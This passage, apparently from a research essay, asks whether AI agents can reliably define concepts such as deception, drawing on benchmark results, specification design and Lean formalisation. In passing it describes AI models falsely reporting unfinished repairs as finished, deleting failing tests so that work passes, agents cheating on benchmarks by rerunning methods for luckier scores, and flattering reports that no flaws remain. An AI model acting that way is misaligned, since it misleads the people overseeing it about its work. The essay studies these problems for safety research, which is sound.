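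Even compared with individual people, Opus does worse than its kappa suggests. Two people agreed on 68% of verdicts on average, while Opus and a person agreed on only 64%. Opus has the higher kappa because kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Two judges who each accept 32% of cases at random would agree on about 56% of them (0.32² + 0.68²). If one of them accepted 60% instead, they would agree on only about 46%. So Opus seems to be about as good as a person at telling better counterexamples from worse ones, but it accepts too many.

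Its disagreements with people were nearly all in one direction. Five people judging 60 cases gives 300 verdicts to compare with Opus's, and the published figures imply this breakdown:

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Opus accepts | 84 | 96 |
| Opus rejects | 12 | 108 |

A person agreed with Opus 90% of the time when it rejected a counterexample, but only 47% of the time when it accepted one. Discarding everything Opus rejected would leave 40% fewer cases to read, but would lose one in eight of the human verdicts that accepted a counterexample. That is good enough for a first sift if there are plenty of counterexamples, but the evidence doesn't support letting the model decide which ones should change the definition. A different judge might do better, since Opus was assessing cases written by another instance of Opus.

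The people's verdicts are also an imperfect standard. One definition was that to accuse someone is to say they did something wrong. The counterexample was a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again." Three people accepted the counterexample, one thought the mother really was accusing the child, and one complained the definition was ambiguous.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

Anthropic has since replaced Opus 4.5 with better models, and a newer set of tests suggests that judging arguments is one of the things they do better. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, wanted to measure how well models reason about questions that nobody can settle with an experiment or a proof. Their index combines three benchmarks:

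- LMCA, which makes up 60% of the index, asks a model to rate arguments against a position and compares its ratings with those of experts. It has 1,461 arguments against 560 positions.
- ACCoRD (20%) tests whether a model's opinions are consistent. For example, the model shouldn't think that two claims are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone.
- DTBench (20%) has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, about situations such as dealing with a copy of oneself.

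LMCA is the most relevant of the three, because rating an argument against a position is much like judging an objection to a definition. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) explains that it rates arguments because people agree on those more easily than on conclusions. For example, nobody knows whether utilitarianism is true, but if someone defends it only for finite cases, both sides can see that an objection about infinite utilities is nearly irrelevant.

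One of their examples is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. An objector replies that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated this objection 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, because the first premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes. As with make-believe, Claude Opus 4 accepted an objection that sounded right, and rated it 0.9. A better objection is that the second premise is implicitly a moral claim.

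The experts agreed fairly well. Between four and six of them rated the same 52 arguments, and after seven or eight hours of discussing their disagreements, only three large ones remained. They agreed on the strength of one argument while disagreeing about whether its conclusion was true. Many of the initial disagreements arose because people had interpreted the position or the argument differently. Some of the disagreement in the Counterexample Game may have the same source, as the complaint about the definition of *accuse* suggests. If so, discussion would bring the human verdicts closer together and make them a better standard for judging models.

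In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index, 73.6, where 0 corresponds to random guessing. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the best achievable score is about 91, because the experts' ratings are noisy and even an ideal judge would score only about 85 on LMCA. With full marks on the other two benchmarks, the total would be 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. Scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, with no sign of levelling off. DTBench is nearly solved, with Claude Fable 5 answering 98% of the questions correctly. Cooper and colleagues loosely expect LMCA scores to start reaching their limit around August 2027.

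The rise is good evidence that models are getting better at ranking arguments, but weaker evidence about whether they are becoming stricter. According to the research group Epoch AI, the LMCA score is the correlation between the model's ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Adding a constant to every rating doesn't change the correlation, so a model that rated every argument 0.2 too high would score the same as one that rated them all correctly. A model could therefore do well on LMCA and still accept twice as many counterexamples as people do.

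The 2025 version of the dataset also had a measure that would detect this, based on the size of the differences between ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, a second expert's ratings differed from the main expert's by 0.14 on average, while the ratings of GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed by 0.21. Letting models "think" before answering made little difference. Cooper and colleagues guess that this was because models had learned to think mainly by practising mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

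*A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* (williawa, 2026) argues against improving models' conceptual reasoning faster than their other abilities. It claims that current models are already somewhat misaligned, and that weak conceptual reasoning is a large part of what stops them from scheming. If that is right, a model good enough to judge definitions of deception without supervision would also be harder to trust with the job.

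### Finding flaws

Opus 4.5 judged 69% of its own counterexamples to Drucker's original definitions valid. That share was 42–50% in the next two rounds and 17–30% from the sixth round on. In the games between the three other models, the share judged valid fell from 48% in the first round to 9% in the last.

These figures are probably too high, since people accepted only about half as many counterexamples as Opus did. If the same ratio holds for first attempts, a bit more than a third of them were valid. Someone with a new definition can still ask for several counterexamples and expect to find a real flaw without much reading. But Drucker's definitions were deliberately simple, so their flaws were easier to find than those in a definition an expert had already worked on.

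The success rate also varied by concept. Opus judged that 55% of its counterexamples to definitions of *neighbour* were valid, but only 12% of those to definitions of *mistake*. Each concept's rate was fairly similar from run to run. A low rate could mean either that the definitions are good or that the model is bad at attacking them.

In the 50-round games, Opus's ratings of the definitions' accuracy rose a little in the first two rounds and then stopped rising, while the share of valid counterexamples kept falling. If those ratings are right, the definitions still had flaws that the models could no longer find.

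Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, is more optimistic about large-scale search. Strohmaier knows of no well-documented case in which AI has solved a philosophical problem, but expects progress from agents that formalise published theories and use tools to construct counterexamples. More computing power should then give better results, because "there are always more counter-examples to consider".

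This seems most plausible for definitions that a program can apply, such as those of actual causation. A program could apply each definition to every rule by which an outcome can depend on four causes, and list the cases where two definitions disagree. Someone would still have to decide which definition was right about those cases, but nobody would waste time on a supposed counterexample that the definition already handled correctly.

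Models can also apply many definitions written in ordinary language. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested them on questions about words with special meanings, such as the defined terms in a contract. On one set of questions, showing DeepSeek V4 Flash the definition raised its accuracy from 70% to 97%. So it is reasonable to let a model check a definition against a list of cases, at least where the wording settles the answer. A definition that says "close proximity", for example, doesn't settle whether a house two miles away is close.

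### Repairing

Over 50 rounds, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95, and Opus's rating of the definitions for conciseness fell from 4.9 to 1.7 out of 5. Accuracy did not improve after the second round. Despite their instructions, the models tended to produce lists of special cases, which looks like the overfitting that Williamson found in philosophers' definitions of knowledge.

Bad counterexamples explain part of this. The repairing model had to respond to every counterexample it received, but Opus judged only 21% of those in the mixed games valid, so about four in five repairs were unnecessary. Drucker and Mahowald report that even valid counterexamples often led to a list of exceptions instead of a better idea.

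Some repairs also undid earlier ones. In the Opus games, the requirement that an expert understand principles, not just know facts, was added and then dropped about four times per run. Definitions of forgiveness were more stable, and nearly all included giving up resentment.

Letting a model see earlier rounds made almost no difference to the share of valid counterexamples (35% with the history and 36% without it), though we might expect it to help the model avoid going back and forth. A more organised record might help more. Clay (2026), in *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, describes a prototype called Pensatura, which stores each argument with its premises and the objections to it, and checks formalised arguments with the proof assistant Lean. It is still unclear whether this leads to better repairs.

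The experiment had no human players, so it doesn't show that people would do better under the same conditions. Five graduate students might also end up with a 95-word definition of *friend* after 50 rounds. Drucker and Mahowald point out that philosophers have improved their definitions of causation, but that took decades, and some of the repairs failed.

Nobody checked Opus's ratings of the definitions. The five people judged only counterexamples, and only from the first five rounds. If Opus can't tell a slightly better definition from a slightly worse one, accuracy could have kept improving, or started to decline, without affecting its ratings. The 50-round games also used a mixture of models that Drucker and Mahowald chose for variety, not strength. Current models may well repair definitions better, but until someone tests them, there is no good reason to leave a chain of repairs unsupervised.

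### Knowing when to stop

The experiment had a fixed number of rounds and instructions to give a counterexample in each one, so it didn't test whether a model would recognise that it had nothing useful to add. By Opus's own ratings, the 50-round games should have stopped after about two rounds.

Opus rejected most of the later counterexamples, which might have served as a warning. But a judge that accepts too many counterexamples will keep the repairs going for too long. When the attacks start to fail, someone still has to work out whether the definition has improved or the attacker has run out of ideas, and nothing in the results suggests that a model can tell which has happened.

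A requirement that is repeatedly added and removed may be a more informative sign. People call someone an expert for understanding a subject and also for being reliably good at something, which might be why the models kept adding and removing the requirement that an expert understand principles. Further repairs won't help if the word has two senses. A person who noticed this pattern could stop the game and separate the senses first, as Carnap did with "confirms".

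## Can a definition be checked without fixing the answer in advance?

A laboratory has to write the problem down before it can ask research agents to define deception. Here is one way the laboratory whose coding model reported unfinished repairs as finished could write it.

### A specification for deception

The laboratory's purpose is to decide how far to trust its models' reports. As the models become more competent, false reports that are mistakes should become rarer, but deceptive ones may just become harder to catch.

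The definition of deception may refer to causes, probabilities, gains and losses, how training shaped a system, and what the system represents. It may say that a model "believes" or "intends" something only if it includes a test for whether the model does. It must not use words like "mislead" or "trick", because they are too close in meaning to "deceive" to explain it.

There are four general conditions:

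- The definition must identify who deceives whom, and about what.
- Changing only the names, places or subject matter of a case must not change the verdict.
- The definition may have at most 150 words.
- At least one general claim about deception must follow from it, if necessary with the help of assumptions that people could test.

The laboratory also lists eight cases. The first three are required, the next three excluded and the last two open.

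1. A model represents a repair as unfinished but says that it has finished, so that the user will believe it. She does, and releases a broken program.
2. A model deletes the only test that a program fails. It then truthfully reports that the program passes all its tests, so that the user will think the program works.
3. A model tells a nervous user that her speech is excellent so that she will believe it, though it represents the speech as mediocre. It is too late to change the speech, and she speaks better for believing that it is good.
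4. A model represents a repair as finished and says so. It is wrong, and gains nothing from the error.
5. A model repeats a false claim that it picked up from internet forums and represents as true. Users always like the answer and always waste time on it, but training never rewarded the claim.
6. A model narrows a fault down to two files and says so. The user looks in the wrong one first, which does the model no good.
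7. A model represents a repair as finished, but only because training rewarded false reports that graders believed.
8. A predatory firefly imitates a mating signal.

In cases 1, 2 and 7, the model does this regularly and gains approval while leaving the user worse off. The verdicts on the two mistakes, cases 4 and 5, are strict because the purpose depends on them. The other verdicts are desiderata. Case 7 is open because it isn't clear whether more competence would stop the false reports, and case 8 is open because the laboratory doesn't need a verdict on insects.

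The table shows whether each of four definitions counts each case as deception. In it, a model's representations count as beliefs and its aims as intentions, an assumption that favors the traditional definition. The functional definition is the 2017 version.

| Case | Wanted | Traditional | Signalling | Functional | Generalised-attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. False report | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
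| 2. Deleted test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Kind lie | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Mistake | No | No | No | No | No |
| 5. Popular mistake | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| 6. Two files | No | No | No | Unclear | No |
| 7. Trained report | Open | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 8. Firefly | Open | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

The signalling definition misclassifies two cases because of its payoff clauses. It excludes the kind lie because the lie harms nobody, and it counts the popular mistake as deception because the mistake happens to benefit the model and harm the users. The functional definition doesn't clearly classify the two files because it doesn't specify what a misinformative state is.

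The traditional and generalised-attitude definitions both get all six decided cases right, but the traditional one breaks the rule about vocabulary because it has no test for whether a model believes or intends anything. Thormann's generalised-attitude definition does better on this rule because it specifies what g-beliefs and g-desires have to do inside a system, and Thormann has suggested how to look for one of the two. It meets this specification best, though it is also the hardest of the four definitions to apply to a real model.

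### A definition that only lists the cases

Another definition also gets all six cases right:

*Deception is reporting an unfinished repair as finished when one represents it as unfinished, reporting that all tests pass after deleting one that failed, or praising a speech that one represents as mediocre.*

Nobody would learn anything from this definition, but on the visible cases it does as well as the best serious definition and better than two of the others, so the laboratory needs some way to reject it.

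The most direct way is to test the definition on a held-out case. Suppose a program playing a war game masses its troops on one flank so that its opponent will defend there, then attacks on the other. The list doesn't include this case, so it fails. A proposer could instead count everything as deception except cases 4 to 6. That would include the war game, but it would also wrongly include a navigation program that sends a driver down a road that closed a minute ago. So the laboratory needs some held-out cases that a definition must include and some that it must exclude.

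The check also needs a fair number of held-out cases. A definition that classified cases at random would get all of six held-out cases right one time in 64. If an agent submitted 150 such definitions, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 91%. With 20 held-out cases, that chance falls to about 1 in 7,000.

Agents do make that many attempts. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to train ten kinds of misbehaviour out of other models. For each kind, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks, while the researchers kept another benchmark hidden. For deception, the agents worked with parts of MASK, and the hidden benchmark was DeceptionBench, which gives models different incentives to deceive. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten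 kinds of misbehaviour. When the agents had only one benchmark, their results did not generalise.

Chen and colleagues warn that each top score is probably too high, because it was the best of roughly 150 noisy results. A monitor caught agents cheating on 39 of the 1,601 methods they proposed. In 26 cases, an agent had run the same method again in the hope of a luckier score. An agent that kept submitting slightly reworded definitions would be doing much the same thing.

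A held-out case is also no longer held out once it has influenced the search. Chen and colleagues used the hidden benchmark to choose which methods to study further, so they tested those methods with a separate audit that had not influenced the choice. Similarly, if the laboratory tells a proposer which held-out case a definition failed, it should move that case to the visible list and write a new held-out case.

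The new case should differ in kind from the visible ones. Artiga and Paternotte give a good counterexample to definitions based on signals. Passion flowers have structures that look like butterfly eggs, and *Heliconius* butterflies, whose caterpillars would eat the plant, avoid places that already have eggs. This looks like deception, but Artiga and Paternotte argue that the flower isn't sending a signal. The example would no longer work as a held-out case for a language model, because it has been published and may be in the model's training data.

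Held-out cases won't reveal a mistake common to all of the laboratory's verdicts, because the same people wrote the held-out cases and the visible ones.

The list also fails the condition about subject matter. If we change the unfinished repair in case 1 to an unfinished translation, the verdict should stay the same, but the list no longer applies. The proposer could replace "repair" with "task", which would be the start of a real definition.

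A length limit is useful against lists only when there are many cases. This list has 33 words, while even a summary of Thormann's definition has over 70 before it explains what a g-belief is, so a limit strict enough to exclude the list would also exclude the best definition in the table. At 11 words per case, a list would exceed the 150-word limit with 14 required cases.

The requirement that something follow from the definition is harder to evade. Artiga and Paternotte already use the functional definition to explain why deception usually benefits the deceiver. The laboratory could also test one of the definition's consequences. If graders always inspect the repair, training can't reward false reports for being believed, so false reports that persist under those graders are errors, unless the model picked up the aim of misleading people somewhere else. Nothing like this follows from a list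 of three incidents.

### What a machine can check

A simple program could count a definition's words and look for forbidden ones. If someone translates the definition into a formal language, a computer can also work out whether the definition applies to a formal model of each case, and the proof assistant Lean can check proofs of the definition's consequences.

The signalling definition shows how this works, because it is already formal. It requires the sender to benefit in the following sense:

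πs(q, R(M)) > πs(q, BR(q))

Here q is the actual state of the world, πs is the sender's payoff, R(M) is how the receiver responds to the signal M, and BR(q) is the response that would be best for the receiver. Suppose the sender and receiver always get the same payoff. Then BR(q) is also the best response for the sender, so no other response can give the sender a higher payoff, and the inequality can't hold. It follows that nobody can deceive someone whose interests are identical to their own.

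Lean could confirm this proof, but not that the game is a good model of case 3, the kind lie. The payoffs in the game depend only on the state and the receiver's action, so a receiver can never do better than by choosing the best action for the true state. But the nervous speaker does better *because* she doesn't know the truth. Artiga and Paternotte note that payoffs should also depend on the signal if signals are costly. The same change would let a modeller include the benefit of a compliment, though nothing in the proof shows that the change is needed.

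Mathematicians run into this problem with much simpler concepts. One well-known theorem is that every continuous function on a compact set (roughly, a closed and bounded one) reaches a maximum. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) describes a plausible Lean version that omits the requirement that the set be nonempty. That version is false, because a function on an empty set has no values and so no maximum. According to the paper, current systems for translating mathematics into Lean accept the faulty version.

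Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited about 10,000 problems from five widely used collections of Lean problems and their variants. Their automatic checks raised 4,833 warnings, and in 398 cases the computer could prove that something was wrong. One problem assumed that no number smaller than N was a period of a certain sequence. This was impossible under the formal definition of "periodic", probably because shifting any sequence by zero places leaves it unchanged. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so a program could prove the theorem without doing the intended mathematics.

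Sometimes people notice a faulty statement only when someone proves it too easily. In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a problem by Paul Erdős, number 124 in an online collection. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's explanation that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, which made the problem follow from a known result. Nobody had noticed until Aristotle found a proof within hours. The proof was correct, but the problem it solved was weaker than the one people had in mind. In Lean Zulip's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a discussion among Lean users, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had said that they first needed confirmation that the statement was right.

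Researchers can deliberately look for such faults. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes a system that translates a textbook into Lean. When a statement looks false, the system's agents try to disprove it, and if they find a counterexample, the system compares the statement with the textbook again. The system withdraws any statement found not to match the textbook, even if an agent has already proved it. The laboratory could have an agent try to prove from its formal definition of deception that nothing is deception, or that everything is. If the agent succeeds, either the definition or the translation is wrong.

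This won't catch less extreme errors in a definition, and the translation can hide a fault. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged that it had changed the meaning of 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the student had made a small slip, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. Lean would not accept the statement as written, so the system corrected it, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning. If something similar happened to a careless definition of deception, the laboratory would be checking a better definition than the one it had received.

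*OEIS Open* (2026) considers this risk fairly low for conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, which mostly involve only elementary operations, and higher for statements that depend on long chains of definitions. A formal statement about deception would probably depend on definitions of belief, gain and training history, and people disagree about most of those.

Lean can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports one, since fixed, that made Lean appear to accept a tiny bogus proof of that theorem. But bugs are a much easier problem than statements with the wrong meaning, because programmers can fix them and others can use a separate checker. Epoch AI uses one called Comparator in its test of AI on Erdős's problems. A model must prove either a conjecture or its negation, and Comparator must accept the proof. No program can check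 that a Lean statement has the right meaning, so the mathematician Thomas Bloom checked the problems that an AI system had translated into Lean.

Claude wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. If AI can write a proof that long and a computer can check it, then proving that a result follows from a definition of deception is unlikely to be the hard part. Most of the difficulty is now in deciding what to prove, which was not a problem for Fermat's theorem because it takes one line to state and mathematicians agree on what it means.

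### How conditions can encode an answer

Changing one label in the table would change which definition wins. The traditional and generalised-attitude definitions would get case 7 wrong if the laboratory labelled it required, and the signalling and functional definitions would get it wrong if the laboratory labelled it excluded. Someone who already preferred one of the functional accounts could ensure that it won by labelling the case required, without arguing for the account itself.

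Artiga and Paternotte openly made a choice like this about the firefly. They say that a definition should preferably cover both intentional and unintentional deception, partly because biologists have long compared adaptations with deliberate behaviour, and partly because writers on animal deception already rely on intuitions about people. This condition counts heavily against every definition based on intention. Before presenting their own definition, they conclude that no existing account meets their conditions, one of which is that a definition should not require harm and benefit.

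The same two people therefore wrote both the conditions and the answer. The argument can still be good, because they give reasons for each condition and readers can reject them. They also allow a definition to exclude agreed examples of deception if its theoretical benefits are large enough to compensate. But the fact that the functional definition covers both people and fireflies is impressive only to someone who already wanted a single definition.

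The choice of conditions is harder to notice when they all seem reasonable. MacDermott and colleagues chose three properties that a measure of goal-directedness should have and proved that their measure, MEG, has them. It is also reasonable to require that two systems that behave in almost the same way get similar scores, much as Shannon required that uncertainty change smoothly with the probabilities. MEG doesn't meet this requirement. Two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores, because that move may change which decisions they face later.

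MacDermott and colleagues report this as a limitation. But if someone else had written the list, this limitation might have been the fourth desideratum, and the paper would have reported three successes and one failure. Garrabrant and colleagues handled this better in their paper on logical induction, whose list of desiderata includes five that their algorithm fails or may fail to meet.

Conditions have to favour some definitions, because a list that favoured none would exclude none. It matters more whether the reason for a condition would make sense to someone whose definition it excludes. A defender of the signalling definition can see why a laboratory deciding how far to trust its models must not confuse popular mistakes with deception, but would have no reason to accept a verdict on case 7 given without argument.

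### Separate authors, rival lists and fixed versions

One remedy is to have some people write the conditions and others write the answers. Mathematicians already do something similar. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of open problems stated in Lean, where contributors are encouraged to keep long proofs in their own repositories and link to them. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose the benchmarks and agents look for methods that do well on them. In their experiment, an agent also had to describe each method before seeing its results and could not change the description afterwards.

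Letting agents write the conditions too would be risky. Bowkis and colleagues expect research agents to eventually propose their own measures of alignment. They think these measures are more likely than human ones to have flaws that are hard to spot, and any flaw would affect all later research that relied on the measure.

Having different people write the conditions and the definition doesn't prevent bias, since whoever writes the conditions may still have a favourite definition. It can also make bad conditions take longer to discover, because people often find out what is wrong with a problem by trying to solve it. For example, nobody noticed the missing hypothesis in Erdős's problem until Aristotle solved it.

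The laboratory could reduce the bias by asking one person who thinks deception requires intention and another who favours a functional account to write a list each, then scoring every definition on both. If the two writers agree on a case, as they probably would on cases 1, 2 and 4, the laboratory can treat their verdict as fairly firm. If they disagree, as they probably would on cases 7 and 8, it should leave the case open. A definition that does well on a list written by someone who rejects it has passed a harder test than one that does well on its own author's list. The main drawback is that the writers may agree on only a few easy cases, which many definitions would get right.

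The laboratory also needs rules for changing the list, because some of its conditions will turn out to be wrong. Without such rules, results can become hard to compare. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that at least five versions of miniF2F, a popular collection of problems, are in use with different corrections, and that researchers often don't report which one they used. *Formal Conjectures* avoids this problem for its own statements by linking each proof to the exact version of the statement it proves.

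The laboratory could number each version of the list and publish a reason for every change. The reason should make sense to someone who doesn't know which definition the change helps. The laboratory should then rescore every definition, including those it had rejected, since one of them may pass the new version. Suppose it decides that the verdict on the kind lie in case 3 should be open after all. The signalling definition would then fail only case 5, where the verdict is strict.

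### Can checkable research help with the rest?

Carlsmith counts attempts to formalise agency as conceptual research, along with the paper on logical induction. Einstein's theory of relativity doesn't count, although it was a huge conceptual advance, because people could test it with experiments and mathematics. So the search for a definition becomes less conceptual as more of the conditions the definition must meet become testable.

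Carlsmith hopes that AI can first take over the alignment research that experiments can check, and that people can then use large amounts of this research to find better ways of evaluating the rest. For instance, researchers could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who don't notice them, and test whether AI help lets those people spot them. The laboratory could do the same with definitions by adding a clause that makes a definition give the wrong verdict on some unlisted case, and it would know the right verdict because it had planted the flaw. Carlsmith also thinks philosophers agree reasonably well about what counts as a forceful objection, even when they disagree about the big questions, so researchers could run similar experiments on those narrower judgements.

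Chen and colleagues' results support the first part of this plan. They collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers for seven of the ten kinds of misbehaviour. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, although the researchers, unlike the agents, could not improve their ideas after seeing results. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to problems that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and defining deception is not yet one of those.

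Bowkis and colleagues doubt that the rest of the plan will follow so easily. On some fuzzy tasks, human judgement is wrong in systematic ways. If training rewards agents for research that people approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be ones that people don't catch. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make. This weakens the experiment with planted flaws, because reviewers could learn to find the flaws that people plant and still miss the ones that agents introduce.

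Another common proposal is to divide the evaluation into smaller questions, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that some of these will still require judgement. In the specification above, for example, the laboratory can divide its evaluation of a definition into eight verdicts, but judging case 7 is as hard as before.

They also warn against counting evidence twice. Ten papers may each suggest that a model is safe, but if all ten depend on one mistaken assumption, they are not much better evidence than one paper. For the same reason, the laboratory shouldn't give much weight to ten copies of a model coming up with the same definition of deception. The copies would share their training and probably their mistakes, whereas the equivalent definitions of randomness at least started from different ideas.

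Other sciences often correct such errors eventually. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled. Experiments and a better theory led physicists to abandon it. A bad definition of deception might last longer, because the experiments that should expose it may use that same definition to decide which answers were deceptive.

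An optimist could reply that conceptual progress is often easy to recognise once someone presents it. Nearly all philosophers accepted Gettier's counterexamples, and Ville could prove his. If agents can produce results like these, we can judge the results ourselves without having to trust the agents.

This reply works quite well for objections and proofs, but not for the claim that a definition has no flaws left. People can judge a counterexample that an agent presents, but they learn very little from a report that it found none, because a careless or flattering agent would give the same report as a thorough one. Rewarding agents for good objections doesn't show how many they missed.

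Planted flaws could help here. If the laboratory hid 20 flaws in various definitions and an agent found 18, its failure to find anything wrong with the next definition would be stronger evidence that the definition is sound than if it had found only five. That failure would still be weak evidence that the definition is free of the kinds of flaws nobody had thought to plant.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing methods of supervision on questions that experts can answer and other people can't. Old definitional problems would suit this. Someone who has never heard of Ville's counterexample to von Mises's definition of randomness could try to judge the definition with an AI system's help, and anyone who knows the counterexample could tell whether that person reached the right verdict. This would test whether AI can help people judge a definition, but not whether it can find the counterexample,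 which is probably in its training data.
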